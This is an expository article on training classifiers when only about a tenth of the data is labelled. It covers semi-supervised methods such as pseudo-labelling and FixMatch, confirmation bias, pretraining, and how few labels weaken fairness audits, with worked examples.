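# Classification with about ten percent of the data labelled: accuracy, calibration and the reliability of fairness audits

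## What it means for a tenth of the data to be labelled

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad credit risks, patients into depressed and not depressed, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. In ordinary supervised learning, the model learns from examples that each have features, which describe the case, and a label, which gives its class. Features are often easy to get, since a bank or a hospital stores them anyway. Labels usually take more work or time, because somebody has to read the file and judge it, or wait to see whether the borrower repays. Many projects therefore start with a large collection of examples, of which only a small share have labels that the developers trust. This share, called the labelled fraction, is often about a tenth.

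A model trained on few labels tends to make more mistakes, and it may make more of them for some groups of people than for others. A fairness audit can reveal such a difference by comparing the model's error rates between groups. The audit also needs trusted labels, so having few of them makes its results less reliable too.

The time needed to label an example depends on the field. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, report that an annotator needs 2 to 15 minutes for a medical image and up to ten minutes for a discharge summary, the report that a hospital writes when a patient leaves. They also report that crowd workers labelled ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, at two images per second. That is the combined rate of many workers, so it is not directly comparable with the time one annotator takes, but far more people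 can recognise a dog than can read a chest X-ray.

*Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of 1,610 discharge summaries that seven clinicians and clinical researchers labelled for ten medical conditions. Each summary received at least two labels per condition, and the work took more than 500 hours. The annotators still disagreed on some labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.95 for depression to 0.71 for chronic neurological disease. A trusted label is therefore the best judgement available, but it may be wrong.

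### Incomplete, inaccurate and inexact supervision

Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* distinguishes three ways labels can fall short, and *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) still divides the field the same way.

Supervision is incomplete when only some training examples have labels. Developers can then use active learning, in which an expert labels a few more examples that look especially informative, or semi-supervised learning, in which the model trains on both the labelled examples and the unlabelled ones as they are.

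Supervision is inaccurate when some of the labels are wrong. Zhou gives the examples of careless or tired annotators and crowd workers who label pictures for small payments. A weak label is a cheap, error-prone label, whether it comes from a crowd worker, a database, another model or a rule. A labelling function is a rule that either gives an example a weak label or abstains. For example, a labelling function might mark a discharge summary as a case of alcohol abuse if it contains "EtOH abuse" (EtOH is clinicians' shorthand for alcohol) and abstain otherwise. It would label thousands of summaries in seconds, but it would mislabel one that reads "no history of EtOH abuse".

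Supervision is inexact when the labels are correct but too coarse. An annotator may record that a photograph contains a car without marking where. In drug research, chemists may know that a molecule works but not which of its many possible shapes is responsible. Wang and colleagues add two forms of inexact supervision. Partial labels list several candidate classes, including the right one, and complementary labels give a class the example does not belong to.

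Zhou uses "weak supervision" as an umbrella term for all three, which makes semi-supervised learning a branch of it. Many practitioners use the term more narrowly, for training on many low-quality labels. In that sense it is an alternative to semi-supervised learning, which uses a few good labels plus unlabelled data. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing the two approaches.

The boundary between incomplete and inaccurate labels is not clean in practice, as Zhou notes. Many semi-supervised methods use pseudo-labelling, in which a model learns from the few trusted labels, assigns labels to unlabelled examples, and then trains on those labels too. For example, Chakraborty, Majumder and Tu (2021), in *Fair-SSL*, accept a pseudo-label when the model gives it a probability above 0.7. The developers then have a problem of inaccurate labels as well as incomplete ones. This is one reason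 why extra data of this kind does not always help. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* warns that performance can fall as the amount of weakly supervised data grows, whereas more trusted labels typically raise it.

### A fraction is not an amount

How much a model can learn from a labelled tenth of a dataset depends on how many examples that tenth contains. ImageNet's usual training set has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes. *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016) describes experiments on random tenths of it, each with about 128,000 labels, or about 128 per class.

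German Credit, a favourite dataset of fairness researchers, describes 1,000 customers of a German bank in the 1970s. Researchers commonly keep 80 percent of the rows for training, as in *LimeOut* (2020). A tenth of those 800 rows is 80 labels. The two "ten percent" settings differ by a factor of 1,600. Even the far harsher ImageNet setting in *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), with 0.2 percent of the labels, leaves about 2,560 of them, 32 times as many as a tenth of German Credit. (ImageNet does have 1,000 classes to tell apart and German Credit two, so the comparison is not entirely fair to ImageNet.)

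The more classes a dataset has, the fewer labels each class gets from a fixed total. *Semi-Supervised Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports results with 10 percent of the labels on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training images, so 10 percent is 5,000 labels. That gives 500 labels per class in CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 50 per class in CIFAR-100, which has 100.

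Published percentages are also imprecise. In *Progressive Representative Labeling for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), the "10%" setting on CIFAR-10 has 4,000 labels (8 percent), and the "1%" setting has 250 (0.5 percent). The number of labels is therefore a more reliable basis for comparing methods across papers.

Each demographic group has only a share of the labels. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 690 men and 310 women in German Credit, and 2.33 good credit risks for every bad one, so about three people in ten are bad risks. On those figures, a random 80 labels would include about 25 women, of whom 7 or 8 would be bad risks if bad risks were equally common in both sexes. That is too few to learn much about errors on women. The count of women is itself doubtful. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that a person's sex cannot be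 recovered from the dataset, although a mistake in the documentation led users to believe it could. The dataset also covers only people the bank lent to, so its labels are not a random sample of all applicants.

### Training, tuning and auditing

Developers need trusted labels for three separate jobs. They use training labels to fit the model's internal parameters. They use tuning labels to choose a method, how long to train, and the score above which a case is called positive. They use audit labels to measure how the finished model performs for each group. The label budget is the total across all three.

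Each job needs its own labels because using a label for one job makes it less reliable for the next. A model is fitted to its training labels, so its error rate on them is too low. Tuning causes a milder version of the same problem. If developers try twenty settings on a small set and keep the best, that setting's score is partly luck. Gao and Gronsbell therefore require the audit data to be independent of the training data.

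Gehrmann and colleagues used a conventional split of their 1,610 labelled summaries, with 70 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing, or roughly 1,127, 161 and 322 summaries. Obesity occurred in 126 of the 1,610, so a test set of that size holds about 25 obese patients. After more than 500 hours of expert work, only those 25 or so cases are available to measure how often the model finds obesity, and dividing them by sex or race leaves even fewer in each group.

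The percentage of labelled data that a paper reports usually refers to training alone. The abstract of *Fair-SSL* describes a method that needs only 10 percent of the labelled training data, which on German Credit means at most 80 labels. But Chakraborty and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the training rows, 160 people, to choose the best of four versions of their method, and tested the winner on 200 labelled rows. That is at least twice as many labels for tuning as for training, and at least two and a half times as many for testing. They also used the labels of all the training data before drawing the 10 percent, when they fitted one simple model to each group and kept only the rows where both models agreed with the recorded label. This screening is legitimate in an experiment on a fully labelled dataset, but a bank with only 80 labels could not repeat it.

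Other studies have neglected tuning too. Wang and colleagues found that research on partial labels lacked principled ways to choose between models, and that inconsistent experimental protocols had made older, simpler algorithms look worse than they are.

Some projects can use nearly all their labels for the audit. In one of Gao and Gronsbell's examples, 872 hospital patients had trusted depression labels and another 28,766 had none, so about 3 percent of the patients were labelled. The classifier was trained by weak supervision, which left all 872 labels available for the audit. Since 27 percent of the patients were non-White, about 235 of those labels would belong to non-White patients, the smaller group.

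### Error rates and a running example

An audit compares specific error rates, which are easier to define with an example. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated a population in which a minority makes up 20 percent, 20 percent of each group are real positives, and the classifier finds 95 percent of the positives in one group and 90 percent in the other. Our example applies these figures to 20,000 people and assigns the lower rate to the minority. We also assume that the classifier wrongly marks 10 percent of the negatives in each group as positive. "Positive" could mean having a disease that the classifier should detect.

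| | Marked positive | Marked negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, really positive | 3,040 | 160 | 3,200 |
| Majority, really negative | 1,280 | 11,520 | 12,800 |
| Minority, really positive | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Minority, really negative | 320 | 2,880 | 3,200 |

This is a confusion table, and four measures follow from it. For the minority:

- The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the classifier marks positive: 720 / 800 = 0.90.
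- The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it marks positive: 320 / 3,200 = 0.10.
- Precision is the share of marked positives that are real: 720 / (720 + 320) = 0.69.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (720 + 2,880) / 4,000 = 0.90.

A group gap is the difference between two groups in any such measure. Here the gap is 5 percentage points in true positive rate, zero in false positive rate, and 1 point in accuracy (0.91 against 0.90). The accuracy gap is small because positives are only a fifth of each group, and the classifier is equally accurate on the negatives in both. An auditor who looked at accuracy alone would see almost no gap, although the classifier misses sick people in the minority twice as often as in the majority.

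Gao and Gronsbell note that precision is hard to compare between groups because it depends on how common positives are. If only 10 percent of the minority were positive and both error rates stayed the same, the classifier would mark 360 real positives and 360 negatives as positive, and precision would drop from 0.69 to 0.50.

Calibration does not appear in the table because it concerns the scores behind the decisions. Most classifiers produce a probability between 0 and 1 and mark a case positive above some threshold, often 0.5. The model is calibrated if those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of 200 people with a score of 0.7, about 140 should turn out positive. A model can be calibrated overall but not within each group. Suppose 160 of the 200 people belong to the majority and 40 to the minority, and that 120 of the majority and 20 of the minority are positive. The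 total is 140, as it should be, but the score of 0.7 is too low for the majority, where the frequency is 75 percent, and much too high for the minority, where it is 50 percent.

So far the example has assumed that the true class of all 20,000 people is known. If the developers instead have labels for a random 2,000 of them, a labelled fraction of ten percent, those labels cover on average 1,280 majority negatives, 320 majority positives, 320 minority negatives and 80 minority positives. The developers can use only the 80 minority positives to estimate the minority's true positive rate. The classifier would miss about 8 of them, compared with 4 at the majority's miss rate. The gap between the groups therefore amounts to a difference of about four people, which is small enough that chance could hide or double it.

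Even this assumes that all 2,000 labels go to the audit. If the developers divide them as Gehrmann and colleagues did, 400 go to the audit. About 16 of those belong to minority positives, and a gap of 5 percentage points among 16 people is a difference of less than one person.

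## How a classifier learns from unlabelled examples

Unlabelled examples show which combinations of features occur and how often, but not which class each example belongs to. They can therefore improve a classifier only if the distribution of features is related to the classes. Every semi-supervised method assumes such a relationship, usually in one of three forms.

The cluster assumption is that examples in the same dense clump mostly share a class. The closely related low-density assumption is that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few examples. The manifold assumption matters when there are many features. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but almost any random choice of those numbers looks like noise. Real photographs lie near a much smaller curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. The manifold assumption is that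 the class rarely changes along this surface. Under this assumption, two photographs probably show the same kind of object if a series of small, realistic changes can turn one into the other, even when their pixels have little in common.

### Finding the clusters and naming them

Suppose a clinic has blood test results for 10,000 patients, and the results form two overlapping humps of equal size, one of healthy patients and one of ill patients. The best cut-off between them misclassifies 10 percent of the patients. If the developers know the general shape of the humps, for example that both are bell curves, they can work out the cut-off from the unlabelled results alone, but not which side of it is the ill one.

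The developers need only a few trusted labels to work out which class is which. A randomly chosen patient's label indicates the right answer 90 percent of the time, so the developers can treat each label as a vote and go with the majority. If the majority is wrong, the classifier reverses every decision and misclassifies 90 percent of patients instead of 10.

| Trusted labels | Chance of naming the sides wrongly | Expected error rate |
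|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 10.2% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 10.1% |

The chance of naming the components wrongly falls exponentially, to roughly a third of its previous value with every two extra labels. In the 1990s, Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover proved the general result that if unlimited unlabelled data reveals the two components of the mixture, the error approaches the best achievable value exponentially fast as labels are added. Without unlabelled data, the developers would also have to use the labels to find the cut-off. The error above the best achievable value would typically fall in proportion to 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so halving it would take twice or four times as many labels, respectively.

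The result requires that the overall distribution split into its components in only one way, which is a demanding condition. Naming the clusters also gets harder as their number grows. With ten equal clusters and 50 random labels, the chance that at least one cluster receives no label is about 5 percent.

### When unlabelled data does not help

Very little of this gain survives without the assumption that each hump is a class, according to *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, a 2008 theoretical paper by Ben-David, Lu and Pál. They imagined a learner that knows exactly how the features are distributed, which is more than any amount of unlabelled data can give. They studied simple classifiers on a single feature, which mark a case positive if it lies above a threshold or inside certain intervals. For smooth distributions, they proved that this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed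 by no more than a constant factor, such as two. The patients could fall ill above any cut-off, and knowing how many patients have each test result does not make one cut-off more likely than another.

They conjectured that the same holds for every family of classifiers and every distribution. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) disagreed in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, presenting cases where unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed without any assumption about the classes. The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem, because developers nearly always assume something. Darnstädt and colleagues note that an assumption connecting the distribution to the classes can dramatically reduce the number of labels needed. *Unlabeled data* (2008) likewise identifies broad categories of problems in which semi-supervised learning clearly beats supervised learning.

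Ben-David and colleagues also calculated that, under one formal version of the cluster assumption, unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about d, the number of features. This limit allows little reduction when the only feature is a single blood test, but a large one for photographs with 3,072 features.

The paper's more worrying examples concern data that does consist of two single-class clusters. If both clusters are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2, their sum has only one peak. The best cut-off is at 1, where the examples are densest, so an algorithm that looks for a sparse region will move away from it. In another example, one cluster is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other on 4 with a standard deviation of 2. There is a dip between them, but cutting there misclassifies about 11 percent of all cases,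 compared with about 8.5 percent for the best cut. The paper gives these errors as about 0.21 and 0.17 because it adds the two clusters' error rates together. In the most extreme example, a cut at the sparsest point doubles the error.

Unlabelled examples can make a classifier less accurate when the clusters in the data don't match the classes. Suppose a set of chest X-rays forms two equal clusters because the images come from two hospitals with different machines, and that 60 percent of the first hospital's patients are ill and 40 percent of the second's. A method that gives each cluster a single class will label everyone at the first hospital ill and everyone at the second healthy. It will misclassify 40 percent of patients, however many labels it has. A model trained on the labelled examples alone could learn to ignore the differences between the machines, and its error would keep falling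 as labels were added.

Developers cannot tell from unlabelled data alone which of these situations they are in. In 2019, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues wrote in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that the conditions for an improvement were still not fully understood.

### Learning from two unlabelled sets

In *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers without any labelled examples. They used two unlabelled sets with different, known proportions of positive examples.

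For example, suppose that 80 percent of the patients at one clinic are ill and 20 percent at another. A candidate classifier marks 74 percent of the first clinic's patients as positive and 26 percent of the second's. If its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same at both clinics, then:

0.8 × TPR + 0.2 × FPR = 0.74

0.2 × TPR + 0.8 × FPR = 0.26

The only solution is a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so the developers know how well the classifier works without having seen anyone's diagnosis. To combine the two rates into one error rate, they also need the share of positives among the patients they will use the classifier on. They can then search for the classifier with the lowest estimated error. The actual method uses a smooth loss function instead of counts, so it can train neural networks.

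Lu and colleagues proved that a single unlabelled set does not allow an unbiased estimate of the error of an arbitrary classifier. The share of patients the classifier marks as ill gives one equation, but there are two unknowns, its error rate on ill patients and its error rate on healthy ones. If half the patients in a set are ill and the classifier marks half the set as ill, it could be right about every patient or about none.

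Two sets work best when their proportions are far apart. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6 × (TPR − FPR) = 0.48, so the developers divide by 0.6, the difference between the two proportions. If 55 and 45 percent of the clinics' patients were ill, the developers would divide by 0.1, which would multiply chance fluctuations in the marked shares by ten. Experiments also showed larger errors when the proportions were closer. On a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rose from 2.3 percent with proportions of 90 and 10 percent to 4.2 percent with 70 and 30. On most of the four image collections, the 90/10 version came close to supervised training with all the labels. Even the 80/20 version beat supervised training with a tenth of the labels.

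The method assumes that ill patients look alike at both clinics, and that healthy patients do too. If the first clinic sees more advanced cases, the classifier's true positive rate will differ between the clinics and the equations will no longer hold. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* that error estimates of this kind often vary widely from sample to sample, which leads to severe overfitting. Needing the exact proportions seems to be less of an obstacle, since Lu and colleagues found that misstating them by up to 20 percent barely changed the results. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) describes a method that needs only one numerical relationship between the proportions of two sets, such as which is larger.

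### Self-training and label propagation

Most projects do have some labelled examples, and the simplest way to extend them is self-training:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict a class for every unlabelled example.
3. Where the model gives a class a probability of at least some threshold, accept that class as a pseudo-label.
4. Train again on the trusted labels and pseudo-labels together, and repeat from step 2.

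A model can learn from its own predictions, as a small example shows. Suppose each example has one feature, and thousands of unlabelled examples are spread evenly over two ranges, from 0 to 4 (all negative) and from 6 to 10 (all positive). The classifier averages the examples of each class and puts the boundary halfway between the averages. The only trusted labels are a negative at 3 and a positive at 10, so the boundary starts at 6.5 and misclassifies the positives between 6 and 6.5.

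If the method now accepts pseudo-labels for all examples at least 1 unit from the boundary, it accepts everything from 0 to 4 as negative, with an average of 2, and everything from 7.5 to 10 as positive, with an average of 8.75. The new boundary is at about 5.4, inside the empty gap, and the classifier no longer makes mistakes. Later rounds bring the boundary close to 5. The examples far from the old boundary were easy to label correctly, and their pseudo-labels improved the model's estimate of where each cluster lies.

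*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which self-training can work as well as full supervision. The high-confidence predictions must be correct, and the retrained model must become more confident about the remaining examples. The process stops early if the second condition isn't met. Failing to meet the first is more harmful, as a later example will show.

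Label propagation uses a graph instead of repeated training. The algorithm links each example to similar ones and weights each link by how similar the two examples are. It fixes the scores of labelled examples at 1 for positive and 0 for negative. It then gives each unlabelled example the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, and repeats this step until the scores settle.

A chain of five examples has a labelled positive at one end and a labelled negative at the other. If all four links are equally strong, the three examples in between get scores of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, so the middle score favours neither class. If a gap in the data makes the link between the third and fourth examples only a tenth as strong as the others, the scores become 0.92, 0.85 and 0.08, and most of the change from positive to negative happens at the gap. The scores minimise the sum, over all links, of the link's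 strength times the squared difference between the scores at its ends. A difference across a strong link adds more to this sum than the same difference across a weak one, so the class boundary falls where the links are weak.

Label propagation applies the manifold assumption, because a label can spread through a chain of similar examples to distant ones. The result depends heavily on how the developers measure similarity. The basic method scores only the examples in the graph, so a new patient would need to be added to the graph or scored by a separate model.

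### Consistency training and FixMatch

Developers often know that certain changes to an example, called augmentations, leave its class the same. For instance, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone mirrors it or shifts it slightly. Consistency training uses this knowledge to learn from unlabelled examples. The model trains on the labelled examples as usual, and it is also penalised when its predictions for two augmented copies of the same unlabelled example differ.

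Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined this with pseudo-labels. Their method alters each unlabelled image in two ways. The weak augmentation mirrors the image half of the time and shifts it by up to 12.5 percent. The strong augmentation applies randomly chosen distortions, such as rotation or a change in contrast and colour, and then blanks out part of the image. A training step has five parts:

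1. Take a batch of 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.
2. Compute the ordinary loss on weakly augmented copies of the labelled images.
3. Predict the class of a weakly augmented copy of each unlabelled image.
4. If the highest class probability is at least 0.95, take that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise ignore the image in this step.
5. Compute the loss of the prediction for a strongly augmented copy of the same image, with the pseudo-label as the target.

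The loss for the unlabelled images is

ℓᵤ = (1/μB) Σ 1[max(q) ≥ τ] · H(q̂, p(y | A(u)))

B is the number of labelled images in the batch and μB the number of unlabelled ones, so μ is 7 here. For each unlabelled image u, q is the list of class probabilities for the weakly augmented copy, and the pseudo-label q̂ is the class with the highest probability. The factor 1[…] is 1 if that probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A(u) is the strongly augmented copy, and p(y | A(u)) is the model's prediction for it. H is the cross-entropy, which here equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the pseudo-label. The total loss is ℓₛ + λᵤℓᵤ, where ℓₛ is the average loss on the labelled images and λᵤ is a weight, set to 1 in most of the experiments.

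For example, suppose the model gives the weakly augmented copy of a photograph a 97 percent probability of being a cat, and the strongly augmented copy only 60 percent. The photograph adds −ln 0.60 = 0.51 to the sum, and training raises the probability of "cat" for the strongly augmented copy. If the first probability had been 80 percent, below the threshold, the photograph would have added nothing. Few images reach the threshold early in training, so the model learns mainly from the trusted labels at first, and more unlabelled images contribute as training continues.

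The method depends on using weak augmentation for the copy that supplies the pseudo-label and strong augmentation for the copy the model trains on. The model can label the weakly augmented copy fairly reliably, and the strongly augmented copy gives it something to learn from that label. When Sohn and colleagues used strong augmentation for both, training diverged. When they used no augmentation for the pseudo-labels, the model overfitted to its own guesses. When they used weak augmentation for both, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45 percent and then collapsed to 12 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

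The choice of labelled examples also mattered. With a single labelled image per class, the model reached a median accuracy of 78 percent if those images were highly typical of their classes, but only 10 percent if they were outliers. This resembles the blood test example, where a few labels name clusters that the unlabelled data has already revealed. A label on a strange case is a poor name for its cluster. (Finding the typical images required models trained on all the labels, so this was a test of the explanation and not a practical recipe.)

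How to use FixMatch on records of people is less clear. A row of German Credit can't be mirrored like a photograph, and changing a customer's income may change the right answer. Sohn and colleagues tested two augmentations that work on any kind of data, using CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. One blends pairs of inputs, and the other adds small changes chosen to alter the prediction as much as possible. The error was 11 percent with the first and 32 percent with the second, compared with 5 percent with the image distortions. Much of FixMatch's success therefore comes from its designers' knowledge of photographs.

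Two later methods change how FixMatch selects pseudo-labels. FixMatch's fixed threshold of 0.95 excludes many examples from classes that are hard to recognise, since the model is rarely that confident about them. *FlexMatch* (2021) sets a separate threshold for each class, so a harder class can have a lower one. *SoftMatch* (2023) replaces the threshold with a weight, so pseudo-labels with below-average confidence count for less instead of being excluded. The average weight is always at least half of the maximum, even at the start of training, when the model is unsure about most images. Both methods use more of the unlabelled data than FixMatch does, at the risk of admitting more wrong pseudo-labels.

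### How a wrong pseudo-label reinforces itself

The earlier number line also shows what can go wrong. The unlabelled examples still lie from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but now only values above 8 are positive, so the class boundary runs through the middle of the upper cluster. The trusted labels are a negative at 7 and a positive at 9. The classifier starts with its boundary at 8 and classifies every example correctly.

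In the first round, the method accepts all examples up to 7 as negative and all those from 9 upwards as positive. These pseudo-labels are all correct, but most of the negatives lie in the lower cluster and pull the negative average down to 2.9, which moves the boundary to 6.2. In the second round, the method accepts everything from 7.2 to 10 as positive, although the values below 8 are negative, so 29 percent of the new positive pseudo-labels are wrong. They move the boundary to 5.3. After a third round, the boundary is close to 5.1, and the classifier labels the entire upper cluster positive. It now misclassifies a quarter of all examples, while the model that used just two labels made no mistakes.

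A negative example at 7.5 starts on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of 0.5. It is on the wrong side by 1.3 after the first round, 2.2 after the second and 2.4 after the third. If distance from the boundary measures confidence, the model becomes more confident in its mistake with every round, and a confidence threshold stops filtering the mistake out. The trusted negative at 7 contradicts the model's predictions, but thousands of pseudo-labels outweigh it. FixMatch gives the trusted labels more influence by averaging the labelled and unlabelled losses separately, but a trusted label still mostly corrects predictions for examples that resemble it.

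Consistency training can go wrong in the same way. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, treat it as learning from noisy labels, because the model's prediction for one altered copy of an example acts as the label for another. If that prediction is wrong, training teaches the model to put the other copies in the same wrong class. These errors are most common where the first model was weakest, which is why some groups of people may benefit little from unlabelled data or even be harmed by it.

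Researchers call this confirmation bias, and the threshold is the main defence against it. Sohn and colleagues measured its effect on CIFAR-10 with one set of 250 labels:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images used at the end of training | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

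With the lowest threshold, the test error nearly equals the share of wrong pseudo-labels, as expected if the model had learned to reproduce them. A higher threshold removes many of the mistakes while losing few images. Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. This result is some evidence against relaxing the threshold as FlexMatch and SoftMatch do, but it comes from a balanced dataset on which the model was already about 95 percent accurate. The differences between the three higher thresholds are also smaller than FixMatch's variation between different sets of 250 labels.

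A threshold works only if the model tends to give its mistakes lower probabilities than its correct answers. If a poorly calibrated model gives most of its mistakes a probability of 0.99, no threshold will separate them from its correct answers.

### Self-supervised pretraining

Developers can avoid pseudo-labels by using the unlabelled examples for self-supervised pretraining, in which the model learns from a task built from the data itself before it learns any classes. One common task is to recognise which altered images are copies of the same original. The model learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, so that such copies have similar representations. Developers then use the trusted labels to fine-tune the model, which adjusts it to the classes they care about, or to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the representations without changing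 the model.

Pretraining cannot reinforce a wrong class prediction, because the model does not predict classes at that stage. The pretraining data can come from elsewhere, and one pretrained model can be reused in many projects. A hospital with 80 labelled images and few unlabelled ones might start from a model that somebody else trained on millions of photographs. The representation may still leave out a detail that matters for the hospital's task, and mistakes in the few labels used for fine-tuning still affect the classifier.

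For some image tasks, pretraining now provides much of the benefit that FixMatch was designed to provide. Zhang, Mai and colleagues started from two widely used pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and a fourth semi-supervised method with fine-tuning on the labelled images alone. They used six datasets on which the pretrained models did poorly without fine-tuning, with between 1 and 80 labels per class. Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone often matched or beat the semi-supervised methods. They tuned every method without labelled data, using seven measures computed from unlabelled images, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

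The researchers thought unlabelled images could still be useful. They fine-tuned several pretrained models in different ways, combined the models' predictions for these images into pseudo-labels, and trained a new model on those. This form of self-training beat the existing semi-supervised methods on most of the tasks. Different models make different mistakes, so a combined pseudo-label is less likely to repeat the error of any single model.

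### Augmentation graphs and learning rates

Recent theory connects augmentation, label propagation and pretraining. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (Oberman, 2026) studies a graph in which two images are strongly linked if both are likely to arise as augmented copies of the same original. A classifier is trained on the labelled images, with a penalty for giving strongly linked images different scores. This is a form of label propagation in which the augmentations determine which images count as similar.

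Under certain conditions, Oberman proves that the expected share of mistakes on the unlabelled examples is at most

C/n + R

where n is the number of labels and C does not depend on n. R measures how strongly the augmentations link examples from different classes. It is zero if augmentation never mixes two classes. Mirroring is harmless for cats, but the mirror image of a digit may look like a different digit or like none, which is presumably why Sohn and colleagues did not mirror the photographs of house numbers in one of their datasets.

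The first term falls in proportion to 1/n, whereas the usual guarantee for supervised learning falls in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many labels cut it to a quarter instead of a half. This is slower than the exponential fall in the blood test example, but the theory does not require the developers to know the shape of the clusters. The theory is also compatible with the negative results of Ben-David and colleagues, because the unlabelled images do not show that a mirrored cat is still a cat. The developers supply that knowledge when they choose the augmentations, and R is the penalty if they are wrong.

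The mathematics behind the faster rate comes from Johnson and Zhang's 2007 work on graphs, which Oberman applied to augmentation. He tested the theory on an artificial graph with 6,000 points and ten equal classes. The effect of removing one label shrank in proportion to 1/n, as the proof requires. The second term was visible in the loss that the algorithm minimises, but the error rate fell to zero with enough labels, even when some links crossed class boundaries. Imperfect augmentations may therefore do less harm than the formula suggests, at least when the classes are as easy to separate as in that graph.

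Oberman suggests using a small labelled sample to estimate how often each candidate augmentation mixes classes, then choosing the best one. Those labels would be used for tuning, so they would count towards the same labelling budget. The guarantee also covers only the unlabelled examples already in the graph. It is still unknown whether it extends to new cases, which most classifiers are meant to handle.

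If the augmentations never mix classes, the graph consists of separate pieces, each with a single class. The faster rate also requires these pieces to be similar in size, which matters for data about people. C grows with the size of the whole graph divided by the size of its smallest piece. This ratio is 10 for ten equal pieces, but 100 if the smallest piece holds only 1 percent of the examples, and the guarantee can then weaken towards the slower 1/√n rate. A piece that small has a 61 percent chance of receiving none of 50 random labels, in which case no label can reach it through the graph.

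## How much accuracy is lost as labels shrink

On standard image datasets, the best methods lose about 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy when they train with a tenth of the labels instead of all of them. Supervised training without pretraining or unlabelled data can lose 18 points or more. The loss depends heavily on the task, and a project with few labels should often expect a larger loss than published results show.

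### ImageNet with 10 and 1 percent of the labels

ImageNet is a convenient starting point because many researchers use the same two labelled fractions, 10 percent (about 128 labels per class) and 1 percent (about 13).

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Vision Transformers*, measured how much unlabelled images help a network that starts without pretraining. A convolutional network, the established design for images, classified 60.2 percent of test images correctly after training on a tenth of the labels. Adding the other 90 percent of the images, more than a million, without labels through FixMatch raised this to 68.5 percent. The same addition raised the accuracy of a vision transformer, a newer design with fewer built-in assumptions about images, from 48.6 to 59.0 percent. The transformer was then still less accurate than the convolutional network trained only on the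 labelled images.

Pretraining had already produced better results. SimCLRv2, a 2020 method that pretrains a big network to match altered copies of the same image, reached 80.9 percent accuracy with a tenth of the labels, according to Oberman. *Semi-supervised Vision Transformers at Scale* (Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2022) then combined pretraining with pseudo-labels. Its method, Semi-ViT, first trains a vision transformer to fill in hidden parts of the training images, then fine-tunes it on the labelled images, and finally trains it on labelled and pseudo-labelled images together. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of the same pretrained networks after fine-tuning alone.

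| Network | Method | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (86 million parameters) | Fine-tuning | 57.4 | 73.7 | 83.7 |
| Base | Semi-ViT | 71.0 | 79.7 | – |
| Large (307 million) | Fine-tuning | 67.1 | 79.2 | 86.0 |
| Large | Semi-ViT | 77.3 | 83.3 | – |
| Huge (632 million) | Fine-tuning | 71.5 | 81.4 | 86.9 |
| Huge | Semi-ViT | 80.0 | 84.3 | – |

With 10 percent of the labels, the Base, Large and Huge Semi-ViT networks were 4.0, 2.7 and 2.6 percentage points less accurate than with all the labels. With 1 percent, they were 12.7, 8.7 and 6.9 points less accurate. Larger networks lost less accuracy, with or without pseudo-labels.

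The Huge network misclassifies 13.1 percent of the test images with all the labels and 15.7 percent with a tenth of them. Because it makes few mistakes to begin with, that 2.6-point gap amounts to 20 percent more mistakes. With 1 percent of the labels, it makes 53 percent more mistakes than with all of them.

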